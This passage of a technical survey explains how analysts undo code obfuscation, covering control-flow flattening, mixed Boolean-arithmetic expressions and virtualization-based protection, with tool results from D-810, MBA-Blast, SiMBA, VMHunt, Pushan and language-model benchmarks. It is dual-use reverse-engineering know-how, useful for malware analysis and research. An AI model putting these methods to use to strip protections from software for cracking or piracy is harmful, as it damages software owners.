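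Quarkslab tried this on a small function that picks one of four formulas based on its input modulo 4. The script recovered all four paths, even when Obfuscator-LLVM had also added opaque predicates and replaced simple instructions with longer ones. But the analysts could look up the obfuscator's patterns in its source code, and they warn that finding these by hand in a closed product can take a long time.

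### What breaks a simple script

Quarkslab's rule for finding original blocks depends on a layout that compilers don't always keep. In the sort, blocks 3 and 7 both end by setting the state to 4. A compiler may store that ending once and have both blocks jump to it. The rule then finds the shared ending and misses blocks 3 and 7, which contain the original code.

*Automated Deobfuscation of Android Native Binary Code* (Kan, Wang and Guo, 2019) deals with this in DiANa, a tool for machine code in Android apps. DiANa walks backwards from the pre-dispatcher until it meets a dispatcher block and treats every block on the way as original. If several parents share an ending, it gives each its own copy. It then executes each original block symbolically, twice if the block has two successors. A block may take its next state from a register that an earlier block filled, so DiANa saves the symbolic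 contents of the registers after each block and starts the successor with them. It also reorders its queue so that most blocks have a saved state when their turn comes.

DiANa's evaluation scores recovery by how many edits turn one control-flow graph into another. Identical graphs score 1, and graphs with nothing in common score below 0. On a flattened bubble sort, DiANa raised the score from 0.200 to 0.818. When the obfuscator also split blocks into pieces, the score rose from −0.160 to 0.726. Across the whole set of small programs, the average after recovery was 0.807 for flattening alone and 0.722 with splitting. Quarkslab's approach didn't run on Android code, so the comparison used DiANa with its saved states and its rules for rejoining split blocks switched off. The averages fell to 0.674 and 0.393, and many blocks lost all their connections.

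A recovered program can have a similar graph to the original and still compute the wrong thing, so Kan and colleagues ran both versions of each program on 1,500 inputs. The outputs always agreed for ordinary flattening, and in 90 per cent of cases with split blocks. They checked the mismatches by hand and attributed them to their test, which skipped calls to other functions. They also tried a published reconstruction of towelroot, a program that takes full control of Android phones and that its makers had protected with Obfuscator-LLVM. For one of its key functions, recovery raised the graph similarity from 0.193 to 0.939.

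Recovery is also harder when the program calculates the state value. Block 7 could set k to 0x5A and then set the state to k XOR 0x5E, which is 4, and a script that searches for constants would find the wrong ones. D-810, a plugin for the decompiler in IDA Pro, handles this by tracking variables backwards. It starts at the end of a block and searches for the instruction that sets the state variable. If that instruction computes the state from k, the plugin searches for the instruction that sets k, continuing into earlier blocks if necessary. It then emulates the collected instructions to obtain the state value, and emulates the dispatcher to find which block runs next.

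D-810 makes its changes in microcode, the intermediate language that the Hex-Rays decompiler uses when translating machine code into C-like text. Working in microcode avoids having to patch the disassembled program directly, and Sophos' *Attacking Emotet's Control Flow Flattening* uses the same approach on the Emotet malware. According to slides on Speaker Deck, HexRaysDeob (2018) was the first plugin of this kind. Its developer had tested it on only one binary, and analysts later wrote versions for particular malware, whereas D-810 works reliably on different binaries.

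If several routes lead into one block, the state at its end may have several possible values. Batteux shows a case with five routes and two values. D-810 copies the shared blocks until each route has its own ending with a single value, then redirects each ending separately. This works for any arrangement of blocks, but it can duplicate a lot of code. The plugin leaves a block alone if it can't determine how the program computes the state. It may simplify the code incorrectly when the state variable is kept in memory, because an instruction that writes through a pointer may change the variable without referring to it directly.

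Batteux and his colleagues tried and failed to write a single rule that covers every kind of flattening, so users have to describe the shape of each obfuscator's dispatcher to the D-810 plugin. Tigress, for example, can replace the switch with a table of addresses or put every block in its own thread. When Batteux opened a function with a 37-entry address table, IDA had turned each block into a separate function and found no path to any of them from the entry. He had to correct this with a script before D-810 could start.

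*IOLLVM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2022) puts a second switch inside each case of the first. Most of the second switch's branches are decoys that alter the outer state variable, and one leaves it unchanged so that the program still works. On 123 source files, the obfuscated basic blocks were on average 29 per cent similar to the originals, compared with 68 per cent for Obfuscator-LLVM's flattening. Li and colleagues expect this to defeat existing scripts, but they did not run any in their experiments. Nested dispatchers can also arise unintentionally. László and Kiss have to flatten C++ try-catch blocks separately from the surrounding code so that errors still reach the right handler, and this puts one dispatcher inside another.

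### Language models on flattened code

*Deconstructing Obfuscation* describes a test in which Grok 2 had to unflatten what appears to be Quarkslab's function with the four formulas. It attached three of them to the wrong condition. For example, it assigned one formula to inputs that leave a remainder of 0 instead of those that leave 3. Flattening separates each calculation from the condition that leads to it, so a reader who understands the blocks but loses track of the state would be likely to make this mistake.

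Telling a model to follow the manual procedure helps. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* tests a prompt that takes the model through finding the dispatcher and state variable, listing each block's next states, and putting the blocks in order. With this prompt, the similarity between GPT5's recovered graph and the original rose from 87.0 to 99.7 per cent on code flattened by Obfuscator-LLVM, and from 84.0 to 100 per cent on Tigress code. The test covered only twelve textbook programs, though, and the models read C code or the compiler's intermediate language, which is easier than working from a binary. The paper also gives an example of tidy but wrong output, in which a function that computed a tree's height by taking the larger of two subtree heights came back as a short function that added them.

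*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) introduced BinDeobfBench in April, a much larger benchmark that starts from binaries. It applies every combination of six obfuscations to 2,092 C and C++ programs, for four types of processor and four levels of compiler optimisation. That makes 2,108,736 programs, although the paper also gives 1,564,816 as the number of binaries actually generated. The models receive a sample of functions as decompiled pseudocode and have to return a readable version.

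Decompiled pseudocode doesn't run, so the benchmark can't test whether the answer behaves like the original. Its score for "semantic preservation" is a weighted average of two similarities. The first compares numerical summaries that a small language model makes of the two functions. The second measures how many parameters, global variables, function calls and return values the functions share. With all six obfuscations applied at once, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.89 per cent, against 58.30 per cent for ChatDEOB, a model fine-tuned for deobfuscation. These scores measure similarity, not the percentage of programs recovered correctly.

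The results for flattening alone show how to read such numbers, because they include the score of the flattened code before anyone had worked on it:

| | Semantic score (%) | Textual overlap with the original (%) | Estimated reading effort (× 10⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened code, untouched | 68.22 | 27.10 | 15.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.17 | 45.99 | 8.78 |
| ChatDEOB | 73.98 | 48.90 | 13.55 |
| D-810 | 75.23 | 82.96 | 6.32 |
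| GPT-4o | 78.16 | 26.69 | 10.54 |

R1 improved the semantic score by only four points, and several other models lowered it. GPT-4o has the best semantic score, although its output resembles the original code no more than the flattened code does. D-810's output is by far the closest to the original text, but D-810 can't handle the combined obfuscations, so the heavier tests leave it out. Current models would probably do better than the older ones tested here.

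*Decoupling is a Necessity* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) presents ReSource, a system that handles the order of a program separately from its content. A small model, trained on pairs of decompiled and source functions, predicts the control skeleton, meaning the loops, conditions and brackets without the calculations. For the sort, this would be two nested loops with an "if" inside the inner one. A larger model then receives the skeleton at the start of its prompt and writes code to fit it. ReSource also adds hints to individual lines, drawn from a database of earlier cases in which a compiler or obfuscator had distorted the source in a similar way.

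ReSource tested its method by using each recovered function as a search query among 10,853 source functions and checking whether the right one was in the first five results. For flattened code, this worked 84 per cent of the time with the full system and 67 per cent with neither the skeleton nor the hints. The skeleton alone reached 86 per cent, so it accounts for the gain on flattening, while the hints help more with heavily optimised code. ReSource did not run the recovered functions either, because a function taken out of its program often lacks definitions it needs. A recovered sort that wrongly put the numbers in descending order would probably still pass this test.

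## Mixed Boolean-arithmetic: a simple sum written as a long expression

Opaque predicates and flattening hide the order in which a program's instructions run, whereas mixed Boolean-arithmetic hides the calculations inside its basic blocks. The bitwise operations in these expressions work on each binary digit of a number separately. AND gives 1 where both inputs have a 1, OR where at least one does, and XOR where exactly one does. NOT flips every digit.

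A well-known disguise for an addition is

x + y = (x XOR y) + 2(x AND y).

In binary, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011. XOR gives 110, which is 6, and AND gives 001, which is 1, so the right side is 6 + 2 × 1 = 8. XOR adds the digits without carrying, AND finds the positions that produce a carry, and doubling moves each carry one place to the left.

Zhou and Main proposed using such identities in *Diversity via Code Transformations* in 2006, when they worked for the software protection company Cloakware. They wanted television security software to look different after every update, so that pirates could not simply compare the new version with the old one.

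### How an addition grows

The right side of the identity contains another addition, so an obfuscator can apply the same rule again. If a stands for x XOR y and b for 2(x AND y), then

x + y = (a XOR b) + 2(a AND b).

For 5 and 3, a is 6 and b is 2, and the result is 4 + 2 × 2 = 8. Each round adds only three instructions to the program, because it can store a and b and reuse them. An analyst who writes the formula out in terms of x and y has to repeat the expressions for a and b, so the number of operations goes from 1 to 4, then 10, then 22. After ten rounds the program executes 31 instructions, but the written-out formula has 3,070 operations.

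Algebra software can't shrink such a formula, because its rules fail when an expression mixes arithmetic and Boolean operations. For example, it can factor xy + xz into x(y + z), but (x AND y) + (x AND z) is not the same as x AND (y + z). If all three variables are 1, the first expression equals 2 and the second equals 0. Zhou and Main reported that commercial packages such as Maple and Mathematica could not simplify their disguised formulas.

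SMT solvers also have difficulty with these expressions. In *MBA-Blast*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) wrote x + y as a 16-term formula with a third variable, z, that cancels out. After five hours, the solver Z3 had not determined whether the two were equal. They also disguised seven common opaque predicates, including 7y² − 1 ≠ x² from X-Tunnel, in 70 ways, and Z3 solved none of them within five hours.

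### Four values that fix the whole expression

A linear mixed Boolean-arithmetic expression is a sum of terms, each of which is a constant times a purely bitwise expression. A plain constant also qualifies, since a number whose binary digits are all 1 stands for −1, and any constant is a multiple of that. Products of variables do not qualify, and neither do bitwise operations on sums. Reichenwallner and Meerwald-Stadler (2022), in *Efficient Deobfuscation of Linear Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Expressions*, give a disguise for x + y that amounts to

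2 NOT(x XOR y) − 2(NOT x AND y) + 3(x XOR y) − 2 NOT y.

Linear expressions look complicated but are easy to simplify. A bitwise operation follows the same rule at every position, and the digit at position i is worth 2ⁱ. If x₀ is the last binary digit of x, x₁ the one before it, and so on, any linear expression E can be written as

E(x, y) = g(x₀, y₀) + 2g(x₁, y₁) + 4g(x₂, y₂) + …

Here g is the same sum of terms, worked out for a single pair of bits. There are only four such pairs, so the four values of g determine E for all 18 quintillion pairs of 32-bit inputs.

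An analyst can find these numbers by running the expression with x and y each set to 0 or 1. The last bit position contributes g(x, y). The other positions contain only zeros and together contribute (2 + 4 + 8 + …)g(0, 0), which wraps round to −2g(0, 0). So E(0, 0) = −g(0, 0), and the other three values of g follow. Two linear expressions that agree on these four input pairs therefore agree on all inputs.

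The disguised expression above gives the following values in the four runs. NOT 0 is −1 and NOT 1 is −2 because of how computers store negative numbers.

| x | y | 2 NOT(x XOR y) | −2(NOT x AND y) | 3(x XOR y) | −2 NOT y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −4 | −2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The analyst now looks for an expression c₀ + c₁x + c₂y + c₃(x AND y) with the same totals:

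c₀ = 0
c₀ + c₁ = 1
c₀ + c₂ = 1
c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 2

Each equation introduces one new unknown, so the system always has a solution. Here c₁ and c₂ are 1 and the others are 0, so the expression is x + y. Three variables need eight runs and eight building blocks, and each additional variable doubles both numbers.

Protectors had known half of this argument for years. In a 2007 paper, Zhou, Main and two co-authors generated disguises using the fact that an identity that holds for single digits also holds for whole numbers. Liu and colleagues proved the converse, which deobfuscation needs. Suppose E is 0 for all inputs, including those where every digit of x is u and every digit of y is v. For these inputs, E equals (1 + 2 + 4 + …)g(u, v), which wraps round to −g(u, v). So g(u, v) must be 0 too. Reichenwallner and Meerwald-Stadler suspect that attackers overlooked the theorem for so long because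 the 2007 paper stated it incorrectly.

MBA-Blast, the tool that Liu and colleagues built on their proof, rewrites each bitwise operation in terms of x, y, x AND y and −1, and then collects like terms. In their main test, it correctly simplified all 10,000 expressions, taking an average of 0.05 seconds each. SSPAM, which searches for known patterns, correctly simplified 2,550. All 70 disguised predicates became solvable once MBA-Blast had simplified them.

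MBA-Blast also simplified all the mixed expressions that Liu and colleagues found in 105 of 132 malware samples protected with VMProtect. They also examined a ransomware program that XORed each file's encryption key with a fixed number and attached the result to the file. A longer formula concealed the XOR, and a victim who simplified that formula could have recovered the key without paying. The same kind of formula can conceal the address that a jump leads to, which matters in virtualized code.

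SiMBA, Reichenwallner and Meerwald-Stadler's tool, evaluates the whole expression on zeros and ones, as in the table above, without first splitting it into terms. It solved all 10,000 expressions in another test set, and even those with five variables took about 1.5 milliseconds. The choice of building blocks affects how readable the result is. An earlier tool, MBA-Solver, used blocks such as x AND NOT y and returned x + y as a sum of three terms. The analyst can choose these blocks in advance, whereas researchers have to learn a neural network's features from data.

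### Products and sums inside bitwise operations

The method is reliable only for linear expressions. For example, x × y and x AND y are equal when both inputs are 0 or 1, but 2 × 3 is 6 and 2 AND 3 is 2, so a tool that skips the check for linearity could mistake one for the other. A constant inside a bitwise operation causes a similar problem. For example, x AND 1 keeps the last binary digit of x and sets the rest to 0, so the same rule no longer applies to every digit. *Deobfuscation of Semi-Linear Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) extends SiMBA to such cases.

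*Scrambler* (2026) divides the harder expressions into polynomial and non-polynomial ones. Polynomial expressions multiply bitwise expressions together, as in

x × y = (x AND y) × (x OR y) + (x AND NOT y) × (NOT x AND y).

For 5 and 3, this is 1 × 7 + 4 × 2 = 15. Non-polynomial expressions also apply bitwise operations to the results of arithmetic. VMProtect, for example, disguises x − y as NOT((NOT x + y) AND (NOT x + y)). MBA-Blast replaces the inner sum, NOT x + y, with a temporary variable t. Since t AND t is t, the expression reduces to NOT t, which is −t − 1. NOT x is −x − 1, so t is −x − 1 + y, and the result is x − y.

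This works when the obfuscator leaves the inner part intact everywhere it occurs. Liu and colleagues concede that several rounds of rewriting can obscure how the parts depend on one another, and that their tool handles only simple cases. Later tools handle more cases. Hex-Rays presented gooMBA, a plugin for IDA Pro, in January 2023, and Jiang Ming, one of MBA-Blast's developers, says their work motivated a Hex-Rays plugin. *Simplification of General Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Expressions* (2023) introduced GAMBA, which also handles polynomial expressions.

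The security company Trail of Bits released a broader simplifier, CoBRA, in April 2026. According to the company's *Simplifying MBA obfuscation with CoBRA* (2026), it simplified 72,960 of 73,066 expressions from seven collections. About 55,000 of these were linear and therefore easy, but CoBRA also solved roughly 8,900 of some 9,000 that mix products with bitwise operations. The 106 failures include expressions that apply a bitwise operation to a product, where carries make each digit depend on those to its right. CoBRA checks every answer before returning it, either with a proof from Z3 or by trying random inputs. The random check is weaker because it can miss differences that occur on only a few inputs.

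### Guessing the formula from inputs and outputs

In program synthesis, the analyst runs the obfuscated code on sample inputs, records the outputs, and has a program search for a short expression that produces the same outputs. Because the search ignores the obfuscated formula, its difficulty depends on the complexity of the original calculation, not on the formula's length.

*Syntia* (Blazytko, Contag and colleagues) treats the search as a single-player game that starts with an unknown expression U. Each move replaces an unknown with a variable or with an operation on new unknowns. Suppose numbers have three bits, so results wrap around at 8, and the samples are (2, 2) → 4 and (4, 5) → 1. Two possible first moves are U + U and U × U. Syntia fills in the unknowns at random and scores the result by how close its outputs are to the correct ones.

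For the input (2, 2), the random expression a + (b + b) gives 6, and (a + a) × (b × a) gives 0. The correct answer is 4, which differs from each in one binary digit. U + U scores higher because 4 and 6 also have the same number of leading zeros. The search therefore spends more time on sums and eventually tries a + b, which matches both samples. It explores widely at first and later concentrates on the most promising branches.

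Blazytko and colleagues tested Syntia on 500 random expressions obfuscated with Tigress. It recovered 448 in the first run and 489 after five runs, taking about four seconds per expression. On Liu and colleagues' 10,000 expressions, it was right only 1,438 times. The expressions in the first test were short before obfuscation, with about four operators and variables on average, while the larger set included expressions with up to ten variables.

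*QSynth*, by David, Coniglio and Ceccato, avoids a new search for every expression by computing tables of short expressions in advance, indexed by their outputs on a fixed set of inputs. If the inputs are (42, 10) and (6, 2), for example, the entry for outputs 52 and 8 is a + b. The real tables used 15 inputs and held about 345,000 expressions each. QSynth obtains the obfuscated formula by symbolic execution and looks up its outputs. If the whole formula has no entry, QSynth looks up its parts, starting with the largest, and replaces each match with a temporary variable until nothing more can be simplified.

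| Test set | Expressions | As short as the original, or shorter | Solver confirmed | Solver refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntia's test set | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Longer originals | 500 | 354 | 413 | 4 |
| Longer originals, also virtualized | 500 | 375 | 401 | 43 |
| Longer originals, also with encoded inputs | 239 | 133 | not reported | not reported |

The length column doesn't measure correctness, so a wrong answer can count as a success there. The second test left 83 answers neither confirmed nor refuted, and the third left 56.

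Bathie, Mouillon and Fijalkow (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Synthesis of Mixed-Boolean Arithmetic*, use brute force instead of clever searching. Their tool, confusingly named SIMBA, uses a graphics processor to try every expression in order of size, counting each operator and variable, so that x + y has size 3. An older test set was too easy, with 90 per cent solved in under a second, so they generated 2,340 harder targets and allowed 60 seconds for each. SIMBA solved nearly all targets up to size 11 and some up to size 16, but none larger. With five variables there are 439 million candidates of size 10, and the number grows exponentially with size.

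When brute force finds an expression, it finds the shortest one that fits the samples. Syntia and QSynth do not guarantee this, and *AI-based Blackbox Code Deobfuscation* (2021) describes such AI methods as "rarely sound or complete", meaning that they can return wrong answers and miss right ones. No method based on samples alone can prove that its answer holds for other inputs. If a protector changes x + y so that it gives a different result for a single 32-bit value of x, sixteen random samples would reveal the change about once in 268 million attempts. An SMT solver could check the answer against the obfuscated formula, but solvers handle long mixed formulas badly.

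Neither route helps much when the hidden calculation is long. Part of a cipher may have no equivalent short enough for synthesis to find, and algebra can only return another long formula. The analyst must also first find the right stretch of code. Blazytko and colleagues warn that if it ends in the middle of a calculation, the resulting expression may be meaningless, and David, Coniglio and Ceccato say that outside their tests an analyst has to choose by hand which value to reconstruct. The published success rates mostly don't account for these steps, which may be why *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for DNN Binaries with MBA Obfuscation* (2026) still describes large-scale automatic recovery as less practical in real programs.

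## Virtualization: recovering a program hidden behind a custom interpreter

Opaque predicates, flattening and encoded arithmetic all leave the program in machine code that the processor runs directly. Virtualization-based obfuscation replaces the machine code with bytecode, whose instruction set no real processor uses, and adds an interpreter that executes the bytecode one instruction at a time. An analyst who disassembles the result sees the interpreter's code, while the original program looks like a block of data.

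Sudhir, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Pushan*, illustrate the problem with a small program that hashes a number, which means scrambling it into another number that is hard to trace back. In slightly simplified form:

```c
hash = 0;
while (input != 0) {
    hash = 33 * hash + input % 10;
    hash = hash ^ (hash >> 3);
    input = input / 10;
}
if (hash == 226292709949525)
    puts("Correct!");
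else
    puts("Wrong!");
```

The symbol ^ stands for XOR, and >> 3 drops the last three binary digits. The loop takes the decimal digits of the input from right to left. For the input 12, it first sets hash to 2, then computes 33 × 2 + 1 = 67. Since 67 >> 3 is 8, the new hash is 67 XOR 8 = 75, and the program prints "Wrong!". For the input 4294967295, the hash is 226292709949525 and the program prints "Correct!".

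### Fetch, decode, dispatch

An obfuscator might turn this program into the following bytecode. Here r0 holds the input, r1 the hash and r2 a temporary value.

```
 0  jz    r0, 8                    ; no digits left: go to 8
 1  mod   r2, r0, 10               ; last digit
 2  mul   r1, r1, 33
 3  add   r1, r1, r2
 4  shr   r2, r1, 3
 5  xor   r1, r1, r2
 6  div   r0, r0, 10               ; remove the last digit
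 7  jmp   0
 8  jne   r1, 226292709949525, 11  ; not equal: go to 11
 9  puts  "Correct!"
10  end
11  puts  "Wrong!"
12  end
```

In a protected file these lines are bare numbers, and only the interpreter gives them a meaning. An interpreter for them, modelled on one that Salwan, Bardin and Potet print in *Symbolic deobfuscation* (2018), looks like this:

```c
int vpc = 0;
while (1) {
    Instruction i = code[vpc];                   // fetch and decode
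    vpc = vpc + 1;
    switch (i.op) {                              // dispatch
    case ADD: r[i.a] = r[i.b] + r[i.c];  break;  // handlers
    case XOR: r[i.a] = r[i.b] ^ r[i.c];  break;
    case JZ:  if (r[i.a] == 0) vpc = i.target;  break;
    /* one case for every other operation */
    case END: return;
    }
}
```

The variable vpc is the virtual program counter, which holds the position of the next bytecode instruction. The interpreter fetches that instruction, decodes it into an operation and its operands, and dispatches to the handler, the machine code that performs the operation. For the input 12, the counter runs from 0 to 7 twice, returns to 0, and then goes to 8, 11 and 12.

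The control-flow graph of this interpreter resembles that of the flattened sort, but each block in the sort had only one or two successors, while a handler can have many because it runs wherever the bytecode needs its operation. The handler for puts runs at positions 9 and 11, and in a longer program dozens of different instructions might follow it. The graph would look much the same if the bytecode computed something else.

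The best-known commercial virtualizers are VMProtect and Themida, and researchers often use Tigress because it is freely available and has many settings. The bytecode language changes with every protected file, so the byte 0x12 might mean addition in one file and multiplication in another. Many interpreters have no central loop, and each handler fetches the next instruction itself and jumps straight to the handler for it. This design is called threaded code. Xu, Ming and colleagues found in *VMHunt* (2018) that Code Virtualizer, a product from Themida's maker, added a fake dispatch loop to mislead analysts. The fake loop accounted for about 90 per cent of the junk code in their test.

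Virtualization makes programs much larger and slower. Sudhir and colleagues protected six pieces of Windows malware, which by their count grew from a total of 1,125 instructions to 531,790 under VMProtect and to more than five million under Themida. Their counts for the individual original pieces, however, add up to only 772. Xu and colleagues cite measurements in which virtualizing a tenth of a program's code slowed it by a factor of 1.9 to 661. Vendors and malware authors therefore usually virtualize only a few sensitive functions, and Oreans, which makes Themida, advertises the feature for "specific blocks of code".

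### Learning the interpreter's language

The direct way to undo virtualization is to learn the bytecode language and translate the program back. Rolles, in *Unpacking Virtualization Obfuscators* (2009), set out a procedure for this and applied it to VMProtect:

1. Reverse engineer the interpreter by hand, once for each obfuscator, and record what every handler does.
2. Find the places where the program enters the interpreter.
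3. Write a tool that produces a disassembler for each protected file.
4. Disassemble the bytecode and convert it into a simpler intermediate language.
5. Shorten the result with standard compiler optimisations.
6. Generate ordinary machine code from it.

The third step deals with the differences between files. VMProtect's paid version scattered junk instructions through the handlers but left the real instructions unchanged and in order, so Rolles could recognise a handler with a text search that skips anything between them. The handlers also disguised constants, for example by negating a byte, rotating its digits and XORing it with a fixed number before using it. The tool extracted these operations and built them into the disassembler.

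VMProtect's language has few operations. It has no AND, OR, XOR or subtraction, and builds the bitwise ones from NOR, which gives 1 only where both inputs have a 0. For example, a AND b becomes NOR(NOR(a, a), NOR(b, b)). It is also a stack language, in which each instruction takes its operands from the top of a pile of numbers and puts its result back there. Without the steps that record processor flags, one of Rolles's examples reads:

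```
push -88
push esp      ; the processor's stack pointer
push 4
add
add
pop  esp
```

The optimiser pairs each pop with the push that supplied the value and replaces both with an assignment. It then substitutes the values into one another and adds up the constants. It reduced the full 16-line example to a single statement, esp = esp − 84.

The original instruction actually subtracted 88. The 4 in the bytecode probably makes up for the first push, which has already lowered the stack pointer by four bytes, and the optimiser does not seem to account for this. A reader would hardly notice such an error, but it could crash a program rebuilt from the listing.

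Rolles's disassembler generator took about 5,000 lines of C++ for one product. In *Static Devirtualization of Themida*, IDontCode and naci (2026) advise against recognising handlers by their patterns, an approach they have tried. Any small change the vendor makes to the handlers can break the tool across a range of versions without warning the user.

### Separating the program from the interpreter in a trace

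Other researchers tried to recover the program without learning the language. An execution trace of a virtualized program mixes the instructions that do the program's own work with far more that only run the interpreter, and the task is to separate the two.

Coogan, Lu and Debray (2011), in *Deobfuscation of Virtualization-Obfuscated Software*, start from system calls, the requests a program makes to print text, open files or otherwise affect anything outside itself. They work back through the trace and keep the instructions that contributed to the arguments of these calls. This is a form of slicing, which reduces a program to the instructions that influence a chosen value.

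Ordinary slicing fails here because it also keeps every instruction that controls whether another one runs. The dispatcher controls whether each handler runs, so the slice would include most of the interpreter. Coogan and colleagues follow only the values. When an instruction reads a value from memory, they look for the instruction that wrote it and ignore how the program calculated the address.

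In the hash program, this rule alone would lose almost everything. The final call prints the fixed text "Wrong!", and no arithmetic on the input contributes to that text. The input only determines which of the two texts the program prints. Coogan and colleagues therefore add a separate analysis that looks for jumps whose destination depends on the processor's flags, the bits that record the outcome of a comparison. They treat these jumps as the original program's branches.

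A factorial program executed 92 instructions before protection and 15,365 under VMProtect. The method kept 222, of which 54 matched the original. Across six programs, it removed at least 95 per cent of the instructions VMProtect added, but found only 38 to 75 per cent of the original ones. With Code Virtualizer, it found 61 to 93 per cent of the original instructions, but removed as little as 54 per cent of the added ones. Code Virtualizer creates artificial links between the program and the interpreter. For example, it may read the constant 1 from a variable that it has increased and decreased many times, which makes all those changes appear relevant.

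Yadegari and colleagues mark each input value as tainted, along with everything the program computes from it. A backward pass marks whatever contributes to the output. The interpreter's own bookkeeping mostly depends on the bytecode, which is fixed, so the analysis can replace its results with constants and delete the code that computes them.

The marking has to be precise. Yadegari and colleagues found that tracking whole bytes hardly simplified a binary search program protected with the commercial tool ExeCryptor, so they track single bits and record which input each mark came from. This helps with expressions such as x XOR x, which is always 0 even when x comes from the input.

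Simplification can also go too far. Suppose a program computes the factorial of its input in a loop, and the analyst records a run with the input 3. The program multiplies 1 by 1, 2 and 3. None of these numbers comes from the input, which only determines how often the loop repeats, so a simplifier that folds constants would reduce the run to "print 6". Yadegari and colleagues avoid this by not carrying constants past a conditional jump that depends on the input. They tested four commercial obfuscators, and the average similarity between the recovered control-flow graphs and the originals ranged from 81 to 87 per cent, depending on the obfuscator.

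Xu and colleagues built VMHunt to find the virtualized code in a large program, a task earlier methods had left to the analyst. The interpreter and the surrounding program both need the processor's registers, its small set of fast storage cells, so the protected program saves all the registers to memory on entering the interpreter and restores them on leaving. VMHunt looks for these saves and restores, even when the obfuscator has disguised them. It pairs a save with a restore if the stack pointer has the same value at both and a jump follows each of them. It then slices backwards from the instructions that pass results to the surrounding program.

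A run of the search tool grep with two virtualized pieces produced a trace of 1,072,446 instructions. VMHunt attributed 299,186 of them to the interpreter and reduced these to 1,613. Symbolic execution turned the 1,613 instructions into formulas, and a solver confirmed that the formulas matched the unprotected code. VMHunt would find nothing in a fully virtualized program, which never switches back to ordinary code, but such programs are rare because virtualization slows them down.

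VMHunt also worked on a ransomware program called "tears", whose author had virtualized the function that generates the encryption key. The key has four parts, all computed from t, the time the ransomware started: t XOR 0xabcd1234, t shifted left by four bits, t AND 0xdeadbeef, and t + 1. The obfuscator had spread the addition over ten operations. A victim who knows roughly when the attack began can try the possible times until a key works.

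Salwan and colleagues go furthest and produce a new program that runs. They taint the input, execute the trace symbolically, and replace every untainted value with the number it had in that run, so (1 + 2) × (x + (6 XOR 3)) becomes 3 × (x + 5). An SMT solver then supplies inputs that lead down other paths, and the tool joins the formulas for all the paths into a tree. Finally, it translates the tree into the intermediate language of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, and LLVM optimises and compiles it.

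They tested this on 20 hash functions, each protected with 46 Tigress settings. All 920 recovered programs gave the right output on the roughly 4,000 inputs tried for each. The originals averaged 196 instructions, the protected versions 1,205 and the recovered ones 119. About 80 per cent of the recoveries took less than five seconds. However, these functions have only one or two paths, and the method writes out a loop as a fixed number of repetitions. The method suits short calculations such as ciphers and checksums, which vendors often want to protect, but it would lose parts of a program with many branches.

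### The branch that the trace misses

A run of the hash program with the input 12 visits every bytecode position except 9 and 10, which print "Correct!" and stop. A graph built from this trace has "Wrong!" as its only outcome. A malware analyst could miss important behavior in the same way, such as a function that only runs on a certain date.

Yadegari's and Salwan's tools try to fill such gaps by symbolic execution. They collect the conditions that held along the recorded path, reverse one of them, and use a solver to look for an input that satisfies the new set. For the hash program, the solver has to find a number whose hash is 226292709949525, which means working backwards through a calculation that mixes multiplication with XOR. Sudhir and colleagues tried this with the solver Z3 and angr, a framework for binary analysis, and Z3 had not found an input after three hours. They ran it on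 the unprotected program, so virtualization did not cause the failure. Salwan and colleagues had predicted in 2018 that a hash inside a branch condition would defeat their method.

An analyst who could read the bytecode would not need such an input, because the instruction at position 8 gives both destinations, 9 and 11, regardless of which one a run takes.

### Pushan: collecting destinations instead of inputs

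Pushan, the tool that Sudhir and colleagues published in March 2026, uses no traces. It builds on an idea that Johannes Kinder had tried on a toy program in 2012, which is to identify each step by its machine address together with the virtual program counter. The puts handler at position 9 and the same handler at position 11 then count as two separate blocks. The tool works as follows:

1. Emulate the protected code from its entry point, with the input as an unknown. Label each block with its address and the current virtual program counter.
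2. Emulate each labelled block only once. If another route leads to it later, add an arrow to the graph and go no further.
3. Where the program computes a jump's destination, ask the solver which values that one formula can take, without the conditions collected along the way.
4. Where two routes meet with different values in the same place, treat the value as unknown from then on. Repeat the exploration until no new unknowns appear.
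5. Simplify the resulting graph and decompile it into C-like code.

The hash program shows why the exploration has to repeat. At position 0 the input is unknown, so the next position may be 1 or 8. If the emulator goes directly to position 8, hash is still 0 and cannot equal 226292709949525, so Pushan treats the comparison like an opaque predicate and drops the branch to "Correct!". But the loop also returns to position 0 with a different value in hash, so Pushan marks hash as unknown. In the next round the comparison can be true or false, and both messages appear in the graph.

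Pushan doesn't check whether a whole path is possible, so it doesn't have to reverse the hash. This also means the graph may include branches that no input can reach. Reading these extra branches takes an analyst time, but that is usually better than missing a branch, which may hide the program's purpose.

At this stage the graph still contains a copy of the interpreter's machinery at every step. Pushan treats the bytecode as constant, which makes most of that machinery redundant. The fetch at position 3 always returns "add r1, r1, r2", so the dispatcher always chooses the ADD handler and the counter always becomes 4. Only the addition affects anything later, so the rest is dead code. Some of Pushan's rules are specific to a product, such as the one that merges the two jumps Themida creates from every conditional jump.

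### How well the recovered graphs match

Sudhir and colleagues protected each of 14 programs once with VMProtect and once with Themida, which gave 28 test files. The recovered control-flow graph was identical to the original in 17 of them. The table shows six of the 14 programs.

| Program | Instructions: original | VMProtect | Themida | Graph similarity: VMProtect | Themida |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
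| Hash check | 51 | 59,976 | 273,381 | 100% | 100% |
| Netsky (malware) | 150 | 162,140 | 679,448 | 96% | 96% |
| zlib, reading a file | 188 | 302,697 | 669,613 | 100% | 100% |
| Huffman coding | 205 | 106,001 | 851,284 | 82% | 92% |
| curl, handling web addresses | 133 | 169,925 | 704,548 | 86% | 76% |
| libpng, decompression | 274 | 378,108 | 1,027,454 | 69% | 47% |

They attribute the low scores for libpng to Pushan removing blocks it classified as empty. Other differences come from leftover branches that do nothing.

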